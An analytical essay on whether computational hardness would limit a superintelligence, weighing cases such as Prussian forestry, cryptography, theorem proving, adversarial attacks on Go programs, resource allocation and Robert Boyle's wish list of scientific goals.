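Amazon can put barcodes on its own floors without asking anyone outside the company. But most environments have several users, and a change that helps one may harm another. Agre and Horswill note that shared and public spaces can be places of conflict, where other people disrupt the arrangements an agent depends on.

Containers saved money mainly by removing work that dockers were paid to do. In 1960 employers on the American west coast agreed to pay $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for dockers, and in return the dockers' union accepted machinery and smaller crews. Shipping lines also had to agree on common sizes and corner fittings, since a container is much less useful if the next ship, crane or lorry can't handle it. A company that runs driverless cars needs permission from regulators, and residents who never ride in the cars still have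 to share the streets with them. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, although city officials objected that stalled cars had obstructed fire crews.

A superintelligence might find a good redesign quickly and still lack the land, money or permission to carry it out. These limits don't come from computational complexity. An agent powerful enough to impose its changes could act without permission, and other people would then suffer the consequences.

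### The planner's forest

James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) begins with a redesign that succeeded by its own measure and then partly failed. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber their forests would yield each year, but old forests were hard to measure because they contained trees of many species and ages. At first foresters estimated the yield by sending teams through sample plots with nails of different colours, one colour for each size of tree. The teams hammered a nail into every tree they passed, and the nails left over showed how many trees of each size there were.

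Later foresters changed the forest itself. They cleared the undergrowth and planted a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows of trees of the same age. This removed the variety that had made the timber hard to calculate. Anyone could now estimate the timber in a whole stand from a few trees, and less skilled crews could fell it.

The first generation of planted trees grew well because, Scott explains, it was drawing on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. The second generation often did worse. He cites an estimate that yields fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Trees of one age and species were also more vulnerable to storms and to insects that specialise in that species. Foresters later tried to replace some of what they had removed by putting up nest boxes for birds and introducing ant colonies that schoolchildren looked after.

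Villagers had used the old forest for grazing, firewood, food and medicinal plants, none of which appeared in the timber accounts. For them the new forest was worse from the start, even while it met the planners' target.

Despite this case, simplifying a forest may sometimes be worthwhile. A plantation whose yield has fallen by a quarter may still produce more saleable timber than a mixed forest, and much of the land that foresters replanted had already suffered from overcutting and grazing. The planners erred by treating whatever they hadn't measured as irrelevant, when some of it was keeping the trees healthy.

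They also had little chance of correcting the error in time. A spruce stand took about 80 years or more to mature, so the damage became clear only about a century after the first planting, by which time pure spruce already covered large areas. A bank that chooses a bad locking rule notices within hours that customers are waiting, and it can change the rule the same day.

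## Problems that resist being avoided

Every way of avoiding a hard problem described so far requires some freedom to change the question, the standard for an acceptable answer, or the surroundings. An agent loses much of that freedom when someone else has fixed the target, when an opponent reacts to its moves, or when several needs compete for the same resources. Even an agent that is free to look for a way around the problem may take too long to find one.

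A complexity theorist who posts as lazygraduatestudent raised several of these cases in a 2016 discussion of Gwern's essay. The commenter accepted that worst-case results can mislead, but maintained that hard problems "come up very naturally, and can't always be circumvented", so an AI would outdo people on them but still be far from omnipotent. Gwern objected that the commenter's main example, the game of Go, doesn't come up naturally. The commenter later gave scheduling flights, proving theorems, finding bugs in programs and protein folding as examples that do. Protein folding now supports the argument less well, because by 2020 AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of many natural proteins. Cryptography, which the commenter offered as a test case, remains a stronger example.

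### Encrypted messages

Worst-case hardness isn't enough to protect a message, because the sender's device picks a key at random and nearly every key must therefore be hard to find. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

Another participant in the discussion suspected that few natural problems are as hard as ciphers, because people design ciphers to be unsolvable. lazygraduatestudent argued the opposite, because a cipher has to be easy for anyone who holds the key. Few hard problems have that property, so designers can't use the most extreme ones. This seems right about the hardest instances, but a good cipher must also be hard in the typical instance, and natural problems rarely come with any assurance of that.

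Nobody has proved that ciphers with short keys can be secure. Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough, because an NP-hard problem may be easy on nearly all random instances. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard, and Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly.

One kind of encryption needs no such assumption. If the key is random, as long as the message, and never reused, every possible message of that length has some key that would produce the same encrypted text. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the text then reveals nothing about the message except its length. A reader with unlimited computing power could list all the possible messages but couldn't tell which one the sender wrote.

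Gwern's answer was that an attacker doesn't have to break the cipher. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, similarly said in his Turing Award lecture that attackers typically bypass cryptography instead of penetrating it. A cipher protects a message only between encryption and decryption. People write the message before that and read it afterwards, and their equipment and habits are usually easier to attack than the cipher's mathematics. An attacker therefore has several ways to learn what a message says, and only one of them involves finding the key.

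The commenter replied that this kind of bypass requires access to one end of the conversation, which people know how to guard. Two people whose devices only edited and encrypted text would be safe from anyone who could not break the cipher or reach a device. Gwern compared this to advising investors to buy low and sell high.

Gwern is probably right that an agent with many possible targets can get around encryption, since somebody will be careless. An agent that needs one particular message is in a weaker position. If the sender and recipient have destroyed the key and every readable copy, an agent that recorded the encrypted text has no way around the encryption. The reply fails completely in that case, but the agent loses only the value of that message.

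### Theorems

A mathematician who wants to know whether a particular conjecture is true can't settle for a different one. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argue that AI will not make open questions in mathematics substantially easier to settle. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and we can measure its difficulty by the difficulty of deciding which statements follow from the accepted axioms.
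2. That decision problem has very high computational complexity.
3. No computer that people could build and use can decide arbitrary instances of such a problem.

The second premise rests on theorems. If a set of axioms is consistent and strong enough for ordinary mathematics, no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof from those axioms. A program can go through all possible proofs in order and will eventually find a proof of a given statement if one exists, but if none exists, it will run forever.

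Simpler parts of mathematics can be nearly as hard. In 1930 Mojżesz Presburger found an algorithm that decides every statement about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any such algorithm needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some statements of length n, once n is large enough, where c is a positive constant. If c were 0.1 and 100 symbols were long enough, some 100-symbol statements would need more than 2^1024 steps, or about 10^308. This result holds whether or not P = NP. The theorem shows only that some short statements have impractically long proofs, although Rabin concluded that this would happen "very often".

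Dean and Naibo recognise that the weak point of their argument is the phrase "arbitrary instances". They note that mathematicians have long had an especially fast test for whether numbers of the form 2^m − 1 are prime. The questions that mathematicians choose to study might also be easier than arbitrary ones, or harder. Dean and Naibo accept that their argument would lose relevance if the cases people care about turned out to be much easier than the worst case. They wrote that it would matter a great deal if automated methods had already resolved a longstanding open question, but in 2024 they knew of no high-profile question whose solution could reasonably be credited to a computer.

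They did discuss some lesser successes, and argued that in each one a program had used a refined form of brute-force search on a question with a simple logical form. One involved colouring whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. In 2016 a SAT solver showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The number of colourings is enormous but finite, so a program could in principle have checked every one.

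The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture in 2026 doesn't fit this description. The conjecture was about how a quantity grows as the number of points increases without limit, so no single arrangement of points could refute it. The AI model had to find an infinite family of arrangements and a proof covering all of them. The question was also 80 years old, so it is the kind of case Dean and Naibo said would matter. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis will be another such case if it survives review.

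Neither result contradicts the theorems behind the argument. The results show that a fixed target may be an easier instance than experts had assumed, but they don't show how many of the remaining open questions are also easier. Some of those questions have no solution of the required kind, because any such system of axioms leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor refute, as Kurt Gödel proved. An agent that had to settle one of these statements could only propose a new axiom, which other mathematicians might not accept.

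### Opponents who adapt

An opponent, unlike a theorem, can respond to a new method by changing tactics. An opponent who knows an agent's method can also choose the instances on which that method does worst. Worst-case analysis often exaggerates the difficulty of everyday problems, but it is a good guide against such an opponent.

Sorting a list is a simple example. One version of quicksort takes the first item, divides the rest into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, and repeats this within each part. A million items in random order take about 25 million comparisons. The same items already in order take about 500 billion, so an opponent who supplies the list can make the method 20,000 times slower. The remedy is to pick the dividing item at random. Any list of a million items then takes about 25 million comparisons on average, because the opponent can't know the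 choices in advance.

Random choices can also protect the weaker side. Suppose a smuggler rolls a ten-sided die to pick one of ten roads, and the guards can watch only three. The guards will catch the smuggler 30 percent of the time, however intelligent they are. To do better, they have to find out which road the smuggler chose or watch more roads. A random key protects a message in much the same way.

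An opponent often only needs to make success too expensive. In the exchange with lazygraduatestudent, Gwern mentioned CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. Spammers could always pay people to solve them, and programs eventually learned to read the text puzzles. But websites kept using text puzzles long after that, because the cost still deterred enough spam.

As lazygraduatestudent pointed out, an AI can beat people at Go without solving the game. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed that such an AI can still have a serious weakness. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by luring KataGo into serious mistakes rather than by playing Go well. Human experts learned to use the same trick unaided, and the weakness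 remained after KataGo was trained further against the attack.

The attackers had advantages that people might lack against a superintelligence. They could practise as often as they liked on a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from its defeats. An opponent with a single attempt against a system that was also learning would have a much harder time. But, as another commenter on Gwern's essay pointed out, people would have their own computing tools.

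Perfect play is probably beyond both people and AIs. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed to find the winner from an arbitrary chess position grows exponentially with the size of the board, whether or not P = NP. lazygraduatestudent argued that such hardness gives people little comfort, because they can't solve the problem either. Gwern objected that this leaves room for an argument attributed to Ramez Naam, that AIs can't solve harder problems than people can and so everyone is equally powerful. Go programs' record against human professionals is evidence against that argument, since a player with a better heuristic can win nearly every game even when neither side plays perfectly.

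In some contests the defender can respond before an attack is possible. After Shor's discovery, cryptographers developed ciphers they believe a quantum computer couldn't break, and the American standards agency NIST published its first three standards for them in 2024. Nobody had yet built a quantum computer large enough to break the old ciphers.

### Sharing out scarce resources

A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* argued that decision makers regularly face NP-hard problems and doubted that even a superintelligence could avoid the difficulty of allocating resources optimally. The only ways around it the commenter could see were not needing the resources or accepting a suboptimal allocation.

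An agent can often avoid a hard problem by accepting slightly less than the optimum. Suppose it has to divide a budget among independent projects. If it can fund part of a project for a proportional share of the benefit, it does best by funding projects in order of benefit per dollar, highest first, until the money runs out. If it has to fund each project in full or not at all, it faces the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. But the same rule then falls short of the optimum by at most the benefit of the first project that doesn't fit. That loss is usually small when the budget covers hundreds of small projects.

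The rule can do badly when there are a few large projects. Suppose the budget is $10 million. One project costs $6 million and brings a benefit of $7 million, while two others cost $5 million each and bring $5.5 million each. An agent following the rule funds the first project and can't afford another, for a benefit of $7 million, although the other two together would bring $11 million. However, three projects have only eight combinations, so the agent can check them all.

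Allocation is harder when the choices affect one another. In 2016 and 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission bought broadcasting rights from some television stations and sold the frequencies to mobile companies, in an auction that raised $19.8 billion. It had to fit the remaining stations into fewer channels without interference between neighbours. This problem resembles graph colouring and is NP-hard in general. The Commission couldn't avoid it, because it had to check whether a station would fit each time it offered that station a new price. Computer scientists built a solver tailored to these instances, and it solved nearly all of them in time. When the solver ran out of time, the Commission assumed that the station wouldn't fit, which could cost money but couldn't cause interference.

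The 2016 discussion included a similar disagreement about flight schedules. One participant said that a schedule doesn't have to be the best possible to be useful, and that computers already do much better than people. The complexity theorist agreed that computers would do better but expected their schedules to stay extremely far from the optimum, and gave no figures. The near-perfect travelling salesman tours show that solutions to an NP-hard problem can come close to the optimum. But given the results on largest cliques, nobody can rule out a large gap for flight schedules from general principles alone.

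Better computation also can't remove scarcity. A hospital with 100 doses of a drug and 300 patients who each need one may work out the best allocation in a second, but 200 patients will still go without. To help them, someone has to make more of the drug or find a substitute, which is the commenter's other way of avoiding the problem. Whether that is possible depends more on chemistry and manufacturing than on the allocation problem.

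### Looking for a detour

An agent may also fail to find a detour that exists. Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018) examined this possibility in *Demons of Ecological Rationality* for the "adaptive toolbox" theory in psychology, which holds that people cope with a complicated world by using simple rules that suit their surroundings, such as the fielder's rule for catching a ball. The rules are easy to apply, but someone or something first has to find the right ones.

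*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) restates and extends the theorem. In its model, an environment is a list of situations. Each situation has cues, such as a smile or a famous name, and actions that count as satisfactory. A rule checks a short list of cues in order and takes the action attached to the first one that applies, or a default action if none does. A toolbox contains one or more such rules and a similar list for choosing between them. Its score is the fraction of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action.

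The task is to find a toolbox of limited size that reaches a set minimum score in a given environment. Even ten actions and ten possible cues allow about 4.3 × 10^45 toolboxes. Otworowska and colleagues proved that the task is NP-hard for any fixed minimum above zero.

The proof uses a network problem, which we can describe with fire stations. A county wants to put stations in at most k towns so that every town has a station of its own or one in a neighbouring town. Deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete. To turn it into a toolbox problem, we treat each town as a situation whose cues are the names of that town and its neighbours. In all of these situations, "act" is the only satisfactory action. We then add a situation with no cues, in which the only satisfactory action is "wait". A rule that acts if the cues include any of k chosen names, and otherwise waits, is right in every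 situation exactly when stations in those k towns would cover the county.

This simplified version requires a perfect score, but the published proofs also cover lower ones. In some environments, a low score is easy to reach. If there are two actions and at least one is satisfactory in each situation, always taking the one that succeeds more often gives a score of at least one half. Hard cases that require a score of one half or less must therefore involve more than two actions, or situations in which no action is satisfactory.

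Rich and colleagues tested several assumptions that might make the search easier, including a promise that a good toolbox exists. Suppose a fast method always found a good toolbox when this promise held. Anyone could then run it on an environment where they didn't know whether a good toolbox existed, and check the result. If the method hadn't found a good toolbox, none would exist. The fast method would therefore solve the original NP-hard problem.

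Adapting the toolbox is still hard when the environment changes by only one cue, action or situation at a time. If a fast method could adjust the toolbox after each such change, an agent could start with an almost empty environment, add one element at a time, and quickly build a toolbox for any environment. The researchers explain that a small change in the environment can require a completely different toolbox, so a process that makes only small improvements may get stuck.

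*Putting it together* (Wareham and Vardy, 2018) proves similar results about redesigning an environment. In its model, simple robots move around a grid, sense nearby squares and alter them to build a structure. The paper considers three tasks: checking whether given robots will build a given structure on a given site, designing robots for a given site, and designing a site for given robots. Unless P = NP, no fast method can do any of these in every case, even with one robot and a structure of a single square.

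Checking a plan is hard because a robot can use the squares as memory and run a very long calculation before it finishes. If the job has to finish quickly and the robots move in step, a designer can check a plan by simulating it, but finding a plan that works is still intractable. The exceptions that Wareham and Vardy found all involve small sites. With nine squares and three types of terrain, a designer can try all 3^9, or 19,683, possible sites, but with a hundred squares there are about 5 × 10^47.

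In each design task, Wareham and Vardy fixed either the robots or the site. A later master's thesis, *The computational complexity of controller-environment co-design using library selection for distributed construction*, studies designing both together. Designing both could be easier in some cases, because the designer can look for a combination that is simple to analyse, much as Drexler's engineers could choose proteins that fold predictably.

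All these hardness results assume that P ≠ NP. Both groups extend their conclusions to randomised methods by also assuming that randomness doesn't make more problems tractable, which most theorists believe. Most importantly, the results concern methods that work for every environment in the model. Rich and colleagues accept that the hard environments may never arise in practice, but respond that a defender of the toolbox theory should then say which features of real environments make the search tractable. A later paper by Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argues that theories of this kind only move the intractability from thinking to evolution. The reply to the complexity objection is open to the same criticism if it assumes that a superintelligence will find whatever way around a hard problem it needs.

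The reply can hold even without a general method for finding detours, because an agent needs them only for enough of its important goals and can often give up a goal for which it finds none. An agent can also copy a toolbox that another has found. A good toolbox may be very hard to find, but in this model it is quick to check and easy to use, so one discovery can serve many agents for a long time. The theorems rule out a fast method that always finds a detour when one exists, but they don't determine how often a capable agent will find one.

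Examples of hard problems being successfully avoided don't settle that question by themselves. Rich and colleagues point out that researchers who study simple rules choose both the task and the environment, so it isn't difficult for them to find a rule that works well. An agent has some of the same freedom if it can choose its goals, but not if its goal is fixed.

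## What the history of engineering shows

No theorem settles how often a capable agent will find a way round a hard problem, so defenders of the reply turn to experience. *10 quick takes about AGI* points to engines and processors, which people design without trying every possibility. It suggests that someone guessing in advance might have thought a modern processor impossible without an intractable amount of trial and error. It takes this as "at least weak evidence" that intractable problems won't block the technologies a superintelligence would want.

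In full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many practical goals seemed to require a search through more designs than anyone could try.
2. People reached many of those goals without such a search.
3. The goals of a superintelligence are similar in the ways that matter.

Therefore, intractability will seldom stop a superintelligence from reaching its goals.

The examples are weaker than they look, because a huge number of possible designs doesn't make a problem hard. Suppose a machine has 100 parts, with ten options for each. There are 10^100 possible machines, but if engineers can test each part separately, they need at most 1,000 tests. Engineers make separate testing possible by fixing in advance how the parts will fit together. A team working on a fuel pump needs to know what pressure the engine requires, but not the shape of the pistons.

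Processor design supports the argument better at a later stage, when designers place the chip's components. Finding the placement with the shortest wires is NP-hard in general, so designers use heuristics, accept somewhat longer wires and still get a chip that works.

### Forgotten failures

The second premise relies on recorded successes. Suppose historians record 90 percent of the attempts that got around an obstacle and 10 percent of those that failed. If half of all attempts succeed, 90 percent of the recorded attempts will be successes. If only a tenth succeed, half of the recorded attempts will still be successes.

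Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, described a little-known failure in *What Engineers Know*, an interview in Invention & Technology. In the years after Sputnik, his department at Stanford worked on a wind tunnel that used a powerful spark to heat gas and drive it to very high speeds. The sparks also tore material off the walls, which contaminated the airstream. Nobody solved this problem, and engineers gradually lost interest in tunnels of that type.

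One way to reduce this bias is to start from a list of goals written before anyone knew which ones people would reach.

### Robert Boyle's list

In the 1660s the chemist Robert Boyle listed 24 things he hoped science would achieve (full text in Royal Society, 2010). In the table, an item is solved directly if people now have what Boyle asked for, and reached by a detour if they have something different that serves much the same purpose. This classification is original to this report, and other readers would classify several items differently.

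| Result | Items, in shortened form |
|---|---|
| Solved directly (9) | Flying; staying and working under water; speeding up growth from seed; turning one metal into another; parabolic and hyperbolic lenses; light, hard armour; finding longitude; drugs for pain, sleep and wakefulness; varnish that releases scent when rubbed |
| Reached by a detour (8) | Longer life; marks of youth such as new teeth; malleable glass; a universal solvent; pendulums at sea; a ship for all winds; great bodily strength; perpetual light |
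| Unmet (7) | Curing wounds at a distance; curing diseases at a distance or by "transplantation"; gigantic size; swimming like a fish through training alone; turning one species into another; needing little sleep; pleasing dreams |

People have got around hard problems in several ways. Medicine and clean water lengthened the average life mainly by preventing early deaths, and did much less to slow ageing. Chemists never found a universal solvent, but they can choose a suitable one for each job. Watches with a balance wheel and spring replaced the pendulum at sea. Engines let ships travel in any wind without sails, but nobody has built the unsinkable ship that Boyle asked for in the same item of his list.

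A goal that specifies its own means leaves little room to avoid hard problems. Two of Boyle's items provide almost a controlled comparison. He wanted people to be able to stay under water for a long time and left the means open, and diving equipment and submarines achieve this. He also wanted people to emulate fish "without Engines by Custome and Education only", which rules out equipment, and nobody has come close.

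By this count, people have met 17 of the 24 goals, or about 71 percent. Excluding substitutes lowers the count to nine. *A wishlist of scientific breakthroughs by Robert Boyle* claims a higher success rate, saying that people have achieved almost everything on the list "in some fashion". Nautilus' *Has Science Realized This 350-Year-Old Alchemist Wish List?* (2015) found a modern counterpart for every item it discussed, but it covered only the most interesting ones.

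Counting loose matches also raises the score. A spokesperson quoted in the Royal Society's *Robert Boyle’s astonishing scientific wishlist* (2010) presented Boyle's hope for cures by transplantation as part of modern medicine. But physicians of Boyle's time used "transplantation" to mean moving a disease from a patient into an animal or plant, and Boyle probably did too. However, according to Nautilus, Boyle himself promised fame to anyone who achieved even "approximations" of the items.

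Boyle's list is still subject to some selection bias. He chose things he thought possible, and some, such as malleable glass, appeared in ancient stories. The list is also famous partly because so much of it came true, and wish lists with fewer successes are exhibited less often.

None of the 24 items on Boyle's list is a computational problem. People in the 1660s couldn't fly because they lacked engines and knew little about how wings work. The Wright brothers first flew about 240 years later. The list is evidence that people often find substitutes for what they first wanted, but it provides little evidence about whether they can get around NP-hardness.

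### The Grand Challenges

The National Academy of Engineering's *21 Century's Grand Engineering Challenges Unveiled* (2008) announced 14 goals for the new century, chosen by a committee of engineers and scientists. The list became well known before anyone could tell whether the goals would be met, so it wasn't selected with hindsight. But the committee did select for feasibility. Its chair, William Perry, said it had picked challenges that "can, through creativity and commitment, be realistically met", most of them early in the century.

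The classification below is again this report's own interpretation. It needs an extra category because half of the challenges have no endpoint.

| Result by late 2026 | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Solved directly (1) | Affordable solar energy |
| Reached by a detour (0) | None in full |
| Unmet (6) | Energy from fusion; carbon sequestration on a useful scale; managing the nitrogen cycle; access to clean water; reverse-engineering the brain; securing cyberspace |
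| No clear finishing point (7) | Better urban infrastructure; health informatics; better medicines; preventing nuclear terror; virtual reality; personalised learning; tools for scientific discovery |

Solar power is the clear success. Solar panel prices fell by about 90 percent during the 2010s, mainly because manufacturers kept improving and expanding production.

AI developers have partly avoided the problem of reverse-engineering the brain. One reason for wanting to understand the brain was to build machines that could do what it does, and developers have gone a long way towards that without a full account of how brains work. But avoiding the problem doesn't help a neurologist who wants to treat dementia.

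Only one of the seven goals that can be completed has been met. That is a poor result, but 18 years is a short time, and John Harrison spent longer on his sea clocks. The unmet challenges also give little support to the objection from complexity. More than two billion people still lack safe drinking water at home, although engineers have known how to purify and pipe water for over a century. The main obstacles are money, maintenance and government, which a faster algorithm would do little to fix.

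### Earthquakes

With earthquakes, people have reached much of their goal without solving the original problem of prediction. According to the US Geological Survey's *ShakeAlert* (2018), nobody has ever predicted a major earthquake, and the agency's scientists don't expect to learn how in the foreseeable future. A prediction has to give the time, place and magnitude, but scientists can only estimate the probability of a significant earthquake in an area over a number of years.

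The probability of an earthquake can be enough to justify strong walls, even if no one can predict the year. The trade magazine ENR reported that Chile's building rules allow for a magnitude-8.5 earthquake every 70 years. If such earthquakes came at random at that average rate, the chance of at least one during a building's first 50 years would be 1 − e^(−50/70), or about 51 percent.

Two earthquakes in early 2010 are the usual evidence that strong buildings save lives. Most of the figures below come from Florida International University's *The 2010 Haitian earthquake aftermath*.

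| | Haiti, 12 January 2010 | Chile, 27 February 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Depth | 13 km | 35 km |
| Distance from the epicentre to a major city | 25 km (Port-au-Prince) | 105 km (Concepción) |
| Population of the main area affected | 4.5 million | 13.7 million |
| National income per person, 2009 | $674 | $10,142 |
| World Bank percentile for government effectiveness, 2009 | 3.3 | 85.2 |
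| Official deaths | 222,570, later raised to 316,000 | 523, with 24 missing |

The lower Haitian figure is the government estimate in ReliefWeb's *Haiti*, and the Chilean one is from the interior ministry, as reported in BusinessGhana's *Death Toll of Earthquake and Tsunami Raised to 523*. The Haitian toll is very uncertain. USGS's *Map of landslides triggered by the January 12, 2010, Haiti earthquake* (2016) puts it at 158,679, based on the surveys USGS considers most reliable, and some estimates are as low as 70,000. Even 70,000 deaths would make Haiti's death rate about 400 times Chile's.

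The earthquakes differed physically, as well as the building standards. Lovett explains in *Why Chile fared better than Haiti* that the Chilean earthquake released about 500 times more energy than the Haitian one, but farther from people and deeper underground. Very large earthquakes also put much of their extra energy into slow vibrations, which knock down walls less effectively. Towns near the Haitian epicentre had the worst shaking in either country. But the comparison from Florida International University rates the shaking in both Port-au-Prince and Concepción as "severe", so physical differences probably explain only part of the gap.

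In *Are Chile's building codes getting too much credit?*, a Christian Science Monitor blogger accepted that good buildings had saved lives but doubted how much credit the building code deserved. Chileans were much richer than Haitians, the blogger argued, and would have built better houses anyway. Many Chileans remembered the 1960 earthquake, the largest on record, while Haiti's last major one had been in 1842. Chile also enforced its rules. The blogger proposed comparing Chilean buildings finished just before and just after the code was revised in the mid-1990s, which would hold most of these differences constant.

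Chile's own history offers some evidence that the rules work. A smaller earthquake near Chillán in 1939 killed more than 20,000 people, many of them in adobe and unreinforced brick buildings, though Chile was also much poorer then. An engineer who inspected new buildings in 2010 told ENR that there was amazingly little structural damage. However, one new apartment block in Concepción toppled and killed eight people.

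The evidence therefore supports the claim that strong buildings prevent most earthquake deaths, but it doesn't isolate the effect of written rules. Strong walls also don't protect people from every danger. Contreras and Winckler, in *Pérdidas de vidas, viviendas, infraestructura y embarcaciones por el tsunami*, attribute 181 of Chile's deaths to the tsunami, while the interior ministry put the number at 124. A building rule also works slowly, because it mainly affects new buildings. If a country replaces 2 percent of its buildings each year, about 55 percent of the old ones remain after 30 years.

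### Propellers without a theory

Engineers also often build things before anyone can explain how they work. Steam engines, for example, came before thermodynamics, which began as an attempt to explain them. Vincenti considered this typical of technology. In his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, he examined propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley carried out at Stanford from 1916 to 1926.

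A propeller blade is a rotating wing, and calculating its thrust exactly means calculating the flow of air around it. *The General Theory of Blade Screws* claimed to give an exact analysis of how propellers work, but aircraft designers still needed reliable figures for real blades. Durand and Lesley, working in the same years, obtained those figures by measurement.

Their method was parameter variation, which means changing one feature of a design at a time, or a few in regular combinations, and measuring the result. Durand, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, describes the first 48 wooden models, each three feet across, which he spread fairly evenly over the range of practical designs. A lever in the wind tunnel measured each model's thrust, and the twist of a spring measured the torque needed to turn it. The efficiency of a propeller is

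T·V / (2π·n·Q),

where T is the thrust, V the speed of the air, n the number of turns per second and Q the torque.

A law of similarity made the experiments far more useful. To a good approximation, propellers of the same shape are equally efficient whenever V/(nD) is the same, where D is the diameter. A three-foot model turning 1,200 times a minute in a 40-mile-an-hour wind can therefore stand in for a nine-foot propeller turning at the same rate in a 120-mile-an-hour wind. The law isn't exact, partly because air friction affects small models differently, so in *Comparison of Tests on Airplane Propellers in Flight* Durand and Lesley checked the model results against five full-size propellers on an aircraft.

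Durand and Lesley eventually tested 125 propellers. According to *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023), aircraft engineers used the resulting catalogue for many years to match propellers to engines and airframes.

This worked because a few features of the blade mattered most and performance changed smoothly between the tested designs. Three values of one feature and two of each of four others give only 48 combinations, but ten values of each of ten features would give ten billion. The similarity law reduced the number of tests further by combining speed, rotation and size into a single quantity. Parameter variation doesn't help break a cipher, because an attacker who changes one digit of a key can't tell whether the new guess is closer.

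Vincenti also knew a case in which testing contradicted engineers' theory. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (2001), he recalls a 1946 calculation of the drag on triangular wings at supersonic speed. The theorist had made the problem solvable by treating air as frictionless. The calculation suggested that moving the thickest part of the wing forward would reduce drag.

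Vincenti's team built one wing with its thickest part 20 percent of the way back and another with it halfway back. The first unexpectedly had more drag. To find out why, the team coated the wings with a slow-drying liquid, which dries faster where the airflow close to the surface is turbulent. The flow stayed smooth over about three quarters of the second wing but only a quarter of the first. Moving the thickest part forward had reduced one kind of drag but increased friction by a larger amount. The solution to the easier problem was correct, but it ranked the two designs in the wrong order, and only a test of the original problem revealed this.

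### Comparing the cases

The table compares several of the cases. The years to wide use are rough estimates, since few inventions have a clear date of adoption.

| Case | Route taken | Was the avoided problem proved hard? | Years from proposal to wide use | What stayed hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude by clock | Building a tool | No, astronomers soon predicted the Moon's motion well enough | About 95 | Making accurate clocks cheaply |
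| Protein design | Changing the goal | Only in simplified models | 30 to 40 | Designing efficient enzymes |
| Registers in compilers | Restating the problem | Yes, NP-complete | About 15 | Choosing which values to move to slower memory |
| Database locking | Arranging the world | Yes, NP-complete | Under 10 | Avoiding delays and deadlock |
| Shipping containers | Arranging the world | Yes, for packing odd shapes in general | 15 to 20 | Stacking containers in the best order |
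| Warehouse robots | Arranging the world | No, merely hard at the time | About 10 | Routing many robots at once |
| Earthquake-resistant building | Changing the goal | No, but still unsolved | Several decades | Tsunamis, old buildings and enforcement |
| Propeller tests | Measuring instead of predicting | No, merely hard at the time | Under 10 | Calculating the airflow exactly |
| Von Neumann's weather control | Observing and correcting | No, though chaos limits long forecasts | Never | Measuring and influencing the atmosphere |

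Most of the cases in the table are well known because they worked, so the proportion of successes is meaningless. The table is more useful for finding what the successes have in common.

Theorists have proved the avoided problem hard, in the form people faced, in only three of the nine cases. People gave something up in all three, but the losses were small enough to accept. Compilers sometimes move the wrong value to slower memory, locking makes some transactions wait unnecessarily, and ports waste crane time. In the other six cases, the obstacle was mostly a lack of knowledge, so success there is much weaker evidence about computational hardness.

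People can avoid a hard problem without knowing it is hard. Database researchers published a locking rule in 1976, three years before Papadimitriou's proof. They wanted a simple guarantee, and the simplest one happened to avoid the hard problem.

Hard problems also tended to reappear elsewhere, as with stacking containers and routing warehouse robots, but a rough answer was enough in both cases.

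How long an idea took to come into wide use seems to depend more on who had to change than on how clever the idea was. A software company could adopt locking in its own product, but containers could not spread widely until ports, shipping lines and dockers changed how they worked. This pattern is tentative because it rests on nine cases, but it matters for predicting what greater intelligence would speed up.

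### From people to superhuman agents

An agent that can do everything engineers can do should find at least the detours they would find. It would probably find more, because it could know every field at once and try far more ideas on paper. An AI model has already disproved the unit-distance conjecture by finding a restatement that experts had missed.

The argument's third premise is less secure, because the goals may differ. Engineers mostly attempt what looks possible, as Perry's committee did. *10 quick takes about AGI* considers far more ambitious goals, such as a technology that could take a person apart atom by atom, and says that developing it might unavoidably require solving an intractable problem. Success with engines and processors is poor evidence about such different goals.

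Speed raises a separate question. Suppose finding a detour takes s years and putting it into use takes r years. An agent that searches k times as fast needs

s/k + r

years in total. Harrison's work on sea clocks took about 34 years from his first design to the successful trial of 1764, and the Royal Navy took about 61 more to supply such clocks regularly. An agent that found the design instantly would have cut the total from 95 years to 61. It could have done better than that, because much of the later delay came from the difficulty of making good clocks cheaply, which is also a design problem. For earthquake-resistant building, nearly all of the time goes into replacing old buildings, and a better design would save little of it unless it also made old buildings cheap to strengthen.

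In the discussion under the post, critics and the author disagreed about how many physical trials a superintelligence would need. One commenter thought that intelligence comes down to trying out possibilities. The author replied that machine learning already greatly reduces the number of experiments researchers need in drug development and materials science. Another commenter objected that the popular claim was that a superintelligence would succeed on its first attempt. The author answered that it didn't have to, because it could run more trials unless people had already confined it to a single attempt, and that it would need far fewer trials than people do.

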